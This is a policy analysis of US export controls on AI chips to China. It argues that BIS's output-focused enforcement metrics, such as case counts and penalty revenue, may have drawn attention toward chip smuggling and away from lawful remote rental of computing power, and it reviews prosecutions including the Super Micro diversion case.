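# How visible enforcement metrics can misdirect AI governance: chip smuggling, remote access and the measurement of effect

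## How the United States restricts AI chips, and how restricted companies still get computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Officials can count the results of its enforcement work, such as cases, fines, seizures and inspections. Many of these involve smuggled chips, but hardly any have involved rented ones. Until November 2026 a company in Shanghai that could not lawfully import the best chips from the American designer Nvidia could lawfully rent them from a data centre in Indonesia. Critics think that the agency's figures therefore misdirect attention towards smuggling.

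### Why computing power matters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, through a huge amount of simple arithmetic on example data, until the model's output is useful. AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. A frontier project, meaning one that works on the most advanced current models, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Epoch AI has spending breakdowns for some of the leading AI companies, and in these between 54% and 62% of the money goes on computing power, meaning chips and time on them.

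A finished model still uses computing power every time someone runs it. A company with more chips can serve more customers, let its models reason for longer before they answer, and run more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank paper critical of chip sales to China, says that running models may become the most important use of computing power if AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors.

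Chips are also easier to control than data or ideas. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory in them, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the most complex machine used to manufacture the chips. A government with influence over these firms can restrict the supply of chips to a whole country.

### The chip rules, 2022 to 2025

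An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad. BIS administers the controls on dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military uses. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that sellers may not send such goods to without a licence. US law also covers some products that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under BIS's authority if its maker used American technology, software or equipment.

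Until 2022 the United States relied mostly on restricting named companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The October 2022 chip rule instead applied to all of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a new category for high-performance chips, required a licence to send them to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS justified the rule on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, plan military operations and watch its own population. BIS put the rule into force before the public comment period had ended, which *Export Controls* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes as a way to prevent stockpiling.

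The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. But it applied only to chips that met two thresholds, one for calculation speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut the data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the test of exchange speed and relied on processing performance and performance density (performance divided by chip area). It extended the licence requirement to more countries and stopped Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries from buying chips that their parents could not buy. The change applied only to chip sales, so it did not affect subsidiaries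 that rented chips.

Nvidia redesigned its chips again. The H20 had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept very fast memory, and it could be exported without a licence until April 2025, when the government began requiring one. An unlicensed shipment of H20s was therefore lawful in March 2025 but a violation in May. By August, BIS had approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, and in December, as the Institute for Progress notes, news came that the Commerce Department would allow the far more powerful H200. Violation counts across these years therefore partly reflect changes in the rules.

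In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for licensing and put some limits on Chinese use of foreign cloud services. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### How to measure a quantity of chips

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length makes scores comparable across number formats, because a chip runs roughly twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists one of the 2023 thresholds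 as 2,400, so Nvidia had left itself a margin of about 1%.

Researchers who estimate a country's total stock of AI chips usually prefer to measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

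The remote access rule of November 2026 applies above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* imply that an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

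Both units measure theoretical speed, which can mislead, as the H20 shows. By the arithmetic above, it is worth 0.15 H100e, yet Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it ran language models over 20% faster than the H100. Running a model usually depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory than on how quickly it calculates, and Nvidia had not cut back the H20's memory. A total in H100e is a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips allows, but it can badly understate how many users the same stock could serve.

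### Five channels

A channel is any route by which a restricted company obtains computing power, or the capability that computing power would buy.

**Licensed purchase** means buying chips that US law permits, either under a BIS licence or because they fall below the thresholds. It leaves a full trail of shipments, invoices and customs entries. The category also includes chips bought before a rule tightened, such as the H800s that reached China before November 2023.

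**Smuggling** is the physical movement of restricted chips into China in breach of US export controls. It often starts with diversion, in which a buyer in a third country acquires chips legally and then sends them to someone barred from having them. Smuggling was illegal throughout the period. It leaves a physical trace because the servers have to be shipped, usually under false papers, and an inspector can visit the declared address to check whether they are there.

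**Remote access** means using chips over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider, without owning or importing them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. Tan writes that such rentals were legal even if the data centre was in the United States. The legal reasoning goes back to an advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) held that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so exports nothing. The provider did not have to ask the customer's nationality, though it could not knowingly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. Morrison Foerster points out, however, that the new rule makes contestable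 assertions about the legal status of some earlier deployments. Because the chips stay at a lawful address, the only traces of a rental are the contract, the payments and the provider's own records, and cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run.

**Domestic chips** are those that Chinese companies design and make, above all Huawei's Ascend series. China encourages their use, but BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls and that using them would also be a violation. That warning is hard to enforce inside China. Domestic chips leave a large physical trace of fabrication plants, power supplies and data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the capacity of one such data centre, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, from outside, in a report listed on its *AI chips* page.

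**Copying capability from the outputs of foreign models**, which developers call distillation, requires far fewer chips than building the same capability from scratch. A company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The chip rules did not cover this, and even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled only the export of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), not the text it produces. Developers commonly forbid distillation in their terms of service, so it is primarily a breach of contract. It leaves records of queries on the developer's servers but no physical trace.

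The same company may both smuggle chips and sell remote access to computing power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American* (2026) reports that US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that the firm also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Agents from the Commerce Department and Singapore's police could check its premises for missing servers, but even if every server were there, the Chinese customers could still be using them.

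### Counting work and measuring effect

An output measure counts what an agency does, while an outcome measure tracks the change the agency exists to bring about. For a traffic police force, speeding tickets are an output and road deaths are an outcome. Police can easily issue many tickets without preventing many deaths, because officers write the most tickets where speeding is common and easy to catch, perhaps on a wide, straight road with few crashes, while people die on unlit country bends that no patrol visits. Tickets may still save lives, but it is impossible to tell from the ticket count alone, because the count rises when drivers speed more or officers work longer hours, and falls when drivers expect a patrol and slow down.

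Guilty pleas and penalties are familiar outputs of export enforcement. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021 and to pay more than $140 million. That sum does not measure how far the software advanced the university's work. Much of the official reporting also describes outputs. The GAO review covered the rules that Commerce had issued, the six agencies it had worked with and the feedback it had sought from industry. A more recent law, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires BIS to give Congress yearly details of licences and of end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is using goods as declared.

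The outcome is harder to define. The mission statement accompanying the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", while the 2022 rule referred to Chinese weapons and surveillance. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a yearly account of how new controls affect American scientific and technological leadership, as a commenter reminded the agency during the 2023 rule-making. Frontier capability is what the most advanced AI models can do at a given time. The chip rules would advance most of these aims by affecting it, so frontier capability is a reasonable outcome to track. It is imperfect because a surveillance system may work well enough with a model some way behind the frontier.

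The comparison with traffic fails in one respect. A driver who speeds on the country bend is breaking the law, and a patrol could catch him. On the usual reading, a Chinese company that rented chips abroad before November 2026 was breaking no law, so BIS could not have brought a case over the rental without a new rule. The question is therefore whether counting violations leads a regulator to neglect channels that contribute more to frontier capability, as much in the rules it writes as in where it sends its inspectors.

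Critics of current practice argue that visible enforcement metrics misdirect policy, because officials who must show results will pursue violations they can prosecute and neglect legal ways of getting computing power. Supporters of putting prosecutable violations first reply that smuggling is a serious source of chips and already illegal, and that a regulator unable to enforce its existing rules would gain little from new ones. Sceptics of supply controls think both sides overstate the importance of choosing between these priorities, since Chinese developers can also use domestic chips, better methods and the outputs of foreign models.

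## The case that counting violations misdirects enforcement

Critics of BIS's metrics have to show that the agency reports its work mainly in counts and that those counts affect what it does. The published record strongly supports the first claim, but support for the second comes mostly from economic theory and the experience of other agencies.

### What BIS counts

For fiscal years 2024 and 2025, BIS had a public performance goal called *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*. BIS promised to reach at least 2,500 companies, governments and other parties, and to increase end-use checks by 25% and "enforcement outcomes" by 15%. It presented the extra checks and enforcement outcomes as a way of "enhancing the effectiveness of our controls". But enforcement outcomes, presumably convictions, penalties and the like, are a measure of output, so BIS could have met the whole goal in a year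 when more restricted chips reached China than ever before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) lists twelve indicators, including the number of exporters trained, the median time to process certain regulations and the share of seminar attendees who gave a high rating. The main enforcement indicator combines criminal and administrative charges with "actions resulting in a deterrence or prevention of a violation". BIS counts these actions but assumes the deterrence, although the wording suggests a measured outcome. It counted 1,846 actions in 2023, against a target of 1,600. BIS also completed 1,509 end-use checks that year, against a target of 830, and attributed the excess to the end of pandemic travel limits and extra money from Congress for Ukraine-related work. It then set the targets for the next two years at 1,840 actions and 1,275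 checks, both below the 2023 results.

One of the twelve indicators does measure how exporters behave, by giving the share of declared export transactions that comply with the rules. That share was 98% or 99% in every year from 2019 to 2023. The indicator leaves out chip rentals, which produce no export declaration, and it presumably counts a server shipped under false papers as compliant until someone discovers the fraud.

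The same budget request contains a better figure outside the indicator table. US exports to Russia in the newly controlled categories had fallen by 96% in number of shipments and about 92% in value compared with the period before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This figure measures the movement of goods instead of officials' work. Its serious limit is that it doesn't show what Russia bought elsewhere, and by BIS's own account the United States supplied less than 6% of Russia's imports before the invasion. Still, BIS could evidently produce such a figure when it wanted to, and the indicator table has no equivalent for chips reaching China.

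The law also requires BIS to tell Congress each year how far its controls have addressed threats to national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 covers this in one sentence, without any measurement. It credits the controls with "a positive impact" and with ensuring that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". The next paragraph gives the average licence processing time, which was 62 days. The claim about diversion is in tension with a case in the same report, in which prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

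Commerce's judgements sometimes depart from the counts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FY 2024 APR* (2025), its annual performance report, downgraded the department's objective on national security and trade enforcement from "Noteworthy Progress" to "Focus Area for Improvement", even though BIS beat its target for end-use checks that year. But the objective covers much besides chips, so the downgrade is weak evidence of how the department thought the chip controls were going.

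### Penalties as a return on investment

Since 2025 officials have relied most heavily on the dollar value of penalties as a measure of enforcement. BIS reported to Congress that penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, an 18-fold increase (the rounded figures give twentyfold). In July, Kessler (2026) repeated the comparison in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony as head of the agency, and added that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties in 2026 as in 2025.

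The increase is real, but 2024 was a very low starting point. In fiscal 2023, BIS imposed $303 million in administrative penalties, $300 million of it on the disk-drive maker Seagate over sales to Huawei. The total for 2025 is only slightly above the level of two years earlier. A single case also accounts for the doubling in 2026. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, is more than twice the $108 million in administrative penalties for all of 2025.

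Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement arm, put the financial argument most directly in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), testifying that the arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. According to the case tables in the annual report, about $174 million of the penalties came from Cadence, a chip-design company that sold to a Chinese military university. (That counts its civil penalty in full, although BIS suspended half of it until Cadence had paid the criminal one.) Most of the forfeitures, $70 million, came from a fraud case over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. These two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the return Peters described. Neither concerned AI chips, and most of Cadence's illegal sales came before the chip rules existed.

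Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has used the same reasoning to ask for more staff. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, he told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves, because "we fine these companies and make way, way more revenue". The Bureau of Industry and Security had already claimed in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* that each agent had generated an average of over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, and that heavy workloads reduced the fines it collected. That average depends on a few very large cases, such as the $1.19 billion that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay in 2017. The same document's figures show that about 150 agents brought in some $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines in fiscal 2024, or roughly $77,000 each.

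Revenue is an odd measure of enforcement, because agents who deterred every violation would collect nothing. The size of a penalty also depends on things that have little to do with the harm done. As Peters explained, the legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, so an expensive shipment exposes a company to a larger fine whatever the buyer does with it. Large American companies can pay such fines, but a shell company in Malaysia that forwards a few racks of servers and then dissolves probably can't. So although counting cases may well favour smuggling cases, as the critics say, judging enforcement by revenue favours cases against companies that can pay.

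The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported that the agency asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027 and promised that "major cases will rise in number, scope, and consequence". Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gives the enacted level for 2026 as $235 million. How BIS proposed to divide the increase matters more for the critics' argument. In Kessler's account, enforcement would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 positions to 669. Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes the rules and handles licences, would get $11.7 million and 38 positions for technical experts to support enforcement actions. The request put about fifteen times as much new money into enforcing existing rules as into Export Administration, although only new rules could have reached rented chips.

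### Why effort follows the count

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard account of what happens when someone has several tasks and only some of them produce measurable results. In their paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a principal, such as an employer or a legislature, wants an agent to carry out two tasks. The agent puts effort *a* into the first and effort *b* into the second. The principal can't observe effort directly. It sees a noisy signal of *a* and no signal of *b*, and pays the agent a fixed sum plus a reward *r* for each unit of the signal.

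Another unit of *a* then earns the agent *r* on average, while another unit of *b* earns nothing. If both tasks are equally tiring, even a very small reward leads the agent to put all its effort into the first. The principal may end up worse off than if it had offered no reward, because an agent on a flat salary has no reason to neglect either task and may do a reasonable amount of both.

Holmström and Milgrom worked out how large the reward should be. In simplified form, the best *r* is proportional to

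*B*ₐ − *s* × *B*_b

Here *B*ₐ and *B*_b are what the principal gains from one more unit of effort on each task, and *s* is the amount by which *b* falls when *a* rises by one unit. Noise in the signal and the agent's dislike of risky pay move the best reward closer to zero without changing its sign. The right reward for the visible task therefore depends on how much invisible work it displaces. If the invisible task is worth three times as much per unit, the reward should be zero or less when each extra unit of visible work displaces at least a third of a unit of invisible work. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage, and why paying teachers by test scores might harm whatever the tests leave out.

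Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip regulator has 100 units of effort. Every five units spent on smuggling produce one case, and each of those units keeps 1,000 H100e out of restricted hands. Each unit spent on rentals (tracing the customers of foreign data centres, for example, or drafting a rule) produces no cases but keeps 3,000 H100e out of restricted hands.

| Effort on smuggling | Effort on rentals | Cases reported | H100e removed |
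|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 300,000 |

A legislator who sees only the third column will rank these choices in exactly the wrong order. Enforcement has diminishing returns because the easiest smugglers are caught first, so dropping either task completely would rarely make sense. If the amount removed grew with the square root of effort, and 100 units spent on either task gave the same results as before, the best split would be 10 units on smuggling and 90 on rentals. That would remove about 316,000 H100e and produce two cases. These results depend on the assumed factor of three. If smuggling were the more productive target, a regulator following the case count would choose correctly, but only by luck.

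The model has to be adapted to fit BIS. The bureau's special agents could not choose between pursuing smuggling and pursuing rentals, because they could hardly investigate conduct that broke no law. That choice belonged to the officials who divided money and staff between investigation and rule-writing, and to the members of Congress who approved the division. They earn no bonus per case, but a good count brings them a larger budget, praise at a hearing or some protection from criticism. These rewards are a weaker incentive than cash and harder to observe, though the 2027 request suggests that they are not trivial.

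The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now call it, would apply to enforcement if large fines had once gone along with effective deterrence. An agency that set out to maximise fines could pick the cases with the richest defendants, raising the total without increasing deterrence.

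In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a crackdown on crime in Washington under President Nixon lowered the recorded crime rate partly because police officers classified thefts as less serious. There is no sign that BIS has falsified anything, but Campbell's law would predict that even an honest agency will gradually come to favor work that shows up in its annual report.

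### Agencies whose results are hard to observe

Some agencies can measure their results fairly easily. A road-building department, for example, can inspect the road. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. He called an agency "procedural" if managers can see the work but not the results. Managers in such an agency tend to supervise how people work because they can't tell whether the work succeeds, and following procedure gradually replaces the agency's original purpose.

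Export enforcement fits this description well. A supervisor at BIS can see how many checks an officer made in Dubai, but nobody can observe the model that a Chinese developer would have trained with chips it never received.

Wilson's account of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, resembles the critics' complaint about chips. The agency was responsible for both accidents and illness, but its early rules dealt far more with accidents. The staff found accidents easier to work on, so the rules could focus on them without anyone deciding that illness mattered less. When a worker falls from a platform, the injury and its cause are obvious, and an inspector can order a railing. But a worker who breathes in a chemical may develop cancer twenty years later in another job, and experts may still disagree about the cause.

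Malcolm Sparrow, who has studied regulators at Harvard, turned this kind of observation into practical advice. In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), he distinguished regulation's effects on the world, the behaviour of the people regulated, the agency's own activities, and how efficiently it uses its resources. He argued that regulators report too much about their activities and too little about the harm they have reduced. They should, he wrote, identify an important problem, decide in advance how they would know whether it was shrinking, and then use whatever tool worked, including ones that produce no cases. By Sparrow's classification, only one of the twelve BIS indicators, the compliance rate of export declarations, measures the behaviour of the people regulated, and none measures effects on the world.

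An end-use check can add to the count of enforcement activity without reducing harm. BIS completed 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after the goods had shipped. If an officer visits a data centre in Johor and finds every declared server in its rack, the check has been done properly and the result is satisfactory. It adds one to the total even if a company in Shenzhen has rented the entire building.

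### How the SEC's case totals grew

The closest documented parallel is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. For years the SEC announced its enforcement results each autumn, often as a record, and used them in its dealings with Congress. It reported 755 enforcement actions for fiscal 2014, then the most in its history. In *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016), law professor Urska Velikonja took more than a decade of the SEC's own case lists, sorted the cases by type and recounted them.

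Many of the actions were by-products of other actions. When a court convicts a broker of fraud, or orders him to stop breaking securities law, the SEC can open a second proceeding to bar him from the industry. The SEC counted this "follow-on" proceeding as another enforcement action, and it also counted routine orders against companies, often defunct, that had stopped filing their accounts. When Velikonja excluded such cases, most of the growth since the early 2000s disappeared. The SEC began publishing a breakdown for fiscal 2015, when 507 of its 807 actions were independent cases and the other 300 were follow-on proceedings or concerned late filings. The headline sums of money were also misleading, because they showed what courts and the SEC had ordered people to pay, which was much more than those people paid.

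BIS's enforcement count can be broken down in the same way, because its annual report lists every case. It reported 53 administrative enforcement actions for fiscal 2025. Twenty-nine were orders denying export privileges to people whom courts had already convicted, the equivalent of the SEC's follow-on proceedings, and the report also counts these separately. Another 13 were temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines, and 11 of those renewed or amended an existing order. Ural Airlines, for example, appears twice because its order came up for renewal in both October 2024 and September 2025. The other 11 actions were settlements over violations that BIS had not dealt with before, and none of the 53 concerned AI chips.

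Criminal convictions show a similar pattern. BIS counted 65 in fiscal 2025 and listed 63, because courts had sealed the other two. Of the 63, 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition, and none involved AI chips. Two concerned the making of chips. One was the Cadence plea, and the other was the conviction of a man who received four months in prison over manufacturing equipment for a listed Chinese company. The Cadence plea and the conviction of a defendant who sent rifle parts to Canada each add one to the total.

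These are all legitimate uses of the agency's powers. Keeping a sanctioned airline cut off from spare parts may well be worth more than many new cases, and BIS concealed nothing. Convictions also lag behind investigations by years, so any that result from the chip-smuggling arrests Peters described in early 2026 will appear in the tables only later. But Congress can't tell from the totals whether BIS is doing more or less about AI chips.

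Velikonja's study is also a limited parallel. She showed that the SEC's totals exaggerated the agency's activity. Her argument that the totals encouraged officials to bring quick and easy cases is plausible, but much harder to show from a list of cases, because the list leaves out cases that nobody brought.

### Whether the counts set priorities

The most natural defence of BIS is that budget documents are written to win funding. Every agency tells Congress about its arrests, but its managers may decide what to work on by quite different means. *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024) provides direct evidence for this. Axelrod, who ran BIS enforcement before Peters, had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to cover more than 32 million exports a year. He called the choice of investigations "a zero-sum game", since taking one on meant leaving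 others.

He responded by changing what BIS measured internally. From fiscal 2024, it tracked how many cases and leads involved a priority technology, such as advanced semiconductors, a priority user, such as a foreign military, or a priority use, such as weapons of mass destruction. Every manager's annual performance plan included a component on this. Within a year, the share of cases involving at least one of these priorities rose from 70% to more than 85%, and the share of leads passed 95%.

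Axelrod also defended publicity. With so few agents, BIS depends on companies policing themselves, and news of large penalties gives them a reason to do so. He reported that significant voluntary disclosures rose by nearly 70% in the 18 months after BIS changed its disclosure policy. He attributed the rise to both the policy change and the agency's higher profile. If he was right, publishing penalties helps bring about compliance as well as recording the agency's work.

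This evidence rules out the crudest version of the critics' claim, that BIS pursues whatever raises the total, but it does less to answer the complaint about rentals. Axelrod's measure is a share of cases and leads. Tracking it can move agents from stolen cars to semiconductors, which is an improvement, but lawful conduct seldom becomes a case, so the share could reach 100% while the largest source of computing power went unexamined. The categories are also broad enough that 85% may be easier to reach than it sounds.

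There are also some signs that published counts have been connected to internal management. In its annual report for 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a monthly report to its head that covered both the measures required by federal performance law and internal ones. The bureau used it to monitor whether senior executives were meeting their targets. This evidence is old, and the bureau was smaller then. More recently, GAO recommended that Commerce carry out long-term workforce planning, and Commerce agreed. This suggests that Commerce had been relying too much on the annual budget request, with its penalty totals, to plan its workforce.

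Some people who find BIS's enforcement too reactive accept nearly all of the case against counting violations and still put smuggling first. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, criticizes the agency for investigating and punishing violations after the fact when it should be watching for them. Chung, a former intelligence officer, would place around ten specialists from the intelligence agencies inside BIS to map smuggling routes and shell companies. He thinks consistent enforcement of the existing rules is needed much more than new rules.

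The documents establish that BIS reports its work to Congress as outputs, that it has used those outputs to justify requests for money, and that the requested money would go overwhelmingly to enforcement. They do not establish that this led BIS to neglect rentals. None of them shows an official setting rentals aside because they would yield no cases, and the neglect may have other causes, including doubts about the agency's legal authority. Records of how senior staff spent their time between 2022 and 2026, or of rejected proposals for a cloud rule, would be much better evidence than any budget document.

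The timing also does not fit the theory well. BIS decided in 2009 that renting computing power was not an export, and it left rentals out of the chip rules in 2022 and 2023, before its leaders began to present fines as a return on investment. It restricted rentals in November 2026, when penalty totals were more prominent than ever. Critics can reply that the agency was counting cases all along, and that the new rule turns some rentals into violations, which BIS can now count.

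## The case for putting prosecutable violations first

People who want BIS to concentrate on smuggling include researchers at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the officials who bring the cases, and groups that lobby for a larger BIS budget. They argue that smuggling is already a crime, that prosecuting it deters some smugglers and exposes others, and that a smuggled chip is harder to take back than a rented one. They rarely defend the case count as a measure of success.

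### Enforcing the rules that exist

Under the usual reading of the law, renting chips abroad was legal before November 2026, so agencies could not punish it. Investigators who dropped a smuggling case would therefore have turned to another violation, such as illegal shipments of rifle parts to Canada, rather than to rentals.

The law limits what prosecutors can charge in smuggling cases too. In *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tighter controls, points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy advanced chips there. Prosecutors can charge the unlicensed export but not the purchase. Burnham wants Congress to change this, so he doesn't think enforcing existing law is enough.

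All this excuses the agents, but not the BIS officials who write the rules. However, a rule on rentals would also need investigators, and a data centre operator that lies about its customers may be harder to catch than one that lies about where its servers are. An agency that can't find missing servers would probably also struggle to detect false names on rental contracts.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued that BIS had too little money to counter chip smuggling. Its median estimate was that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. It estimated that the smugglers in just three cases uncovered by journalists probably made $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year for export enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to grant the $215 million budget increase the president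 had requested, citing prosecutions as evidence that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips. Such comparisons show that smugglers have a strong motive, but they don't show how much smuggling another hundred agents would stop.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". All three were charged with conspiring to violate the export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with two further conspiracy counts, for smuggling goods and defrauding the United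 States, which carry up to five years each.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

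As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's own compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, recounts how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought. The conspirators also filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas.

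Prosecutors gave two figures that many accounts of the case confuse. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth reached China, but this figure covers only the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. The total diverted was presumably larger, since the alleged scheme ran for much longer, but the Justice Department's announcement does not give it. Burnham, for example, treats the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*.

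Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the charges against him are unproven. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro. Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, and an inquiry led by its board found no evidence that the current senior managers knew of the scheme.

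On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is also a fugitive. They now allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that also sells Chinese companies remote access. Shao allegedly financed Megaspeed's servers, ordered them through companies he controlled and helped arrange their shipment to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

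### Other chip prosecutions

The other American cases announced since late 2025 are smaller. Prosecutors accused four people of exporting Nvidia chips through a sham property company in Tampa, Florida. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that 400 A100s reached China before law enforcement stopped two further shipments. A Texas case announced in December 2025 involved $160 million worth of chips. In October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026). The charges came about two years after the last alleged shipments.

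In another case, from March 2026, the alleged smugglers seem to have obtained nothing. Prosecutors say Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, using a false customer in Thailand. A supplier's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

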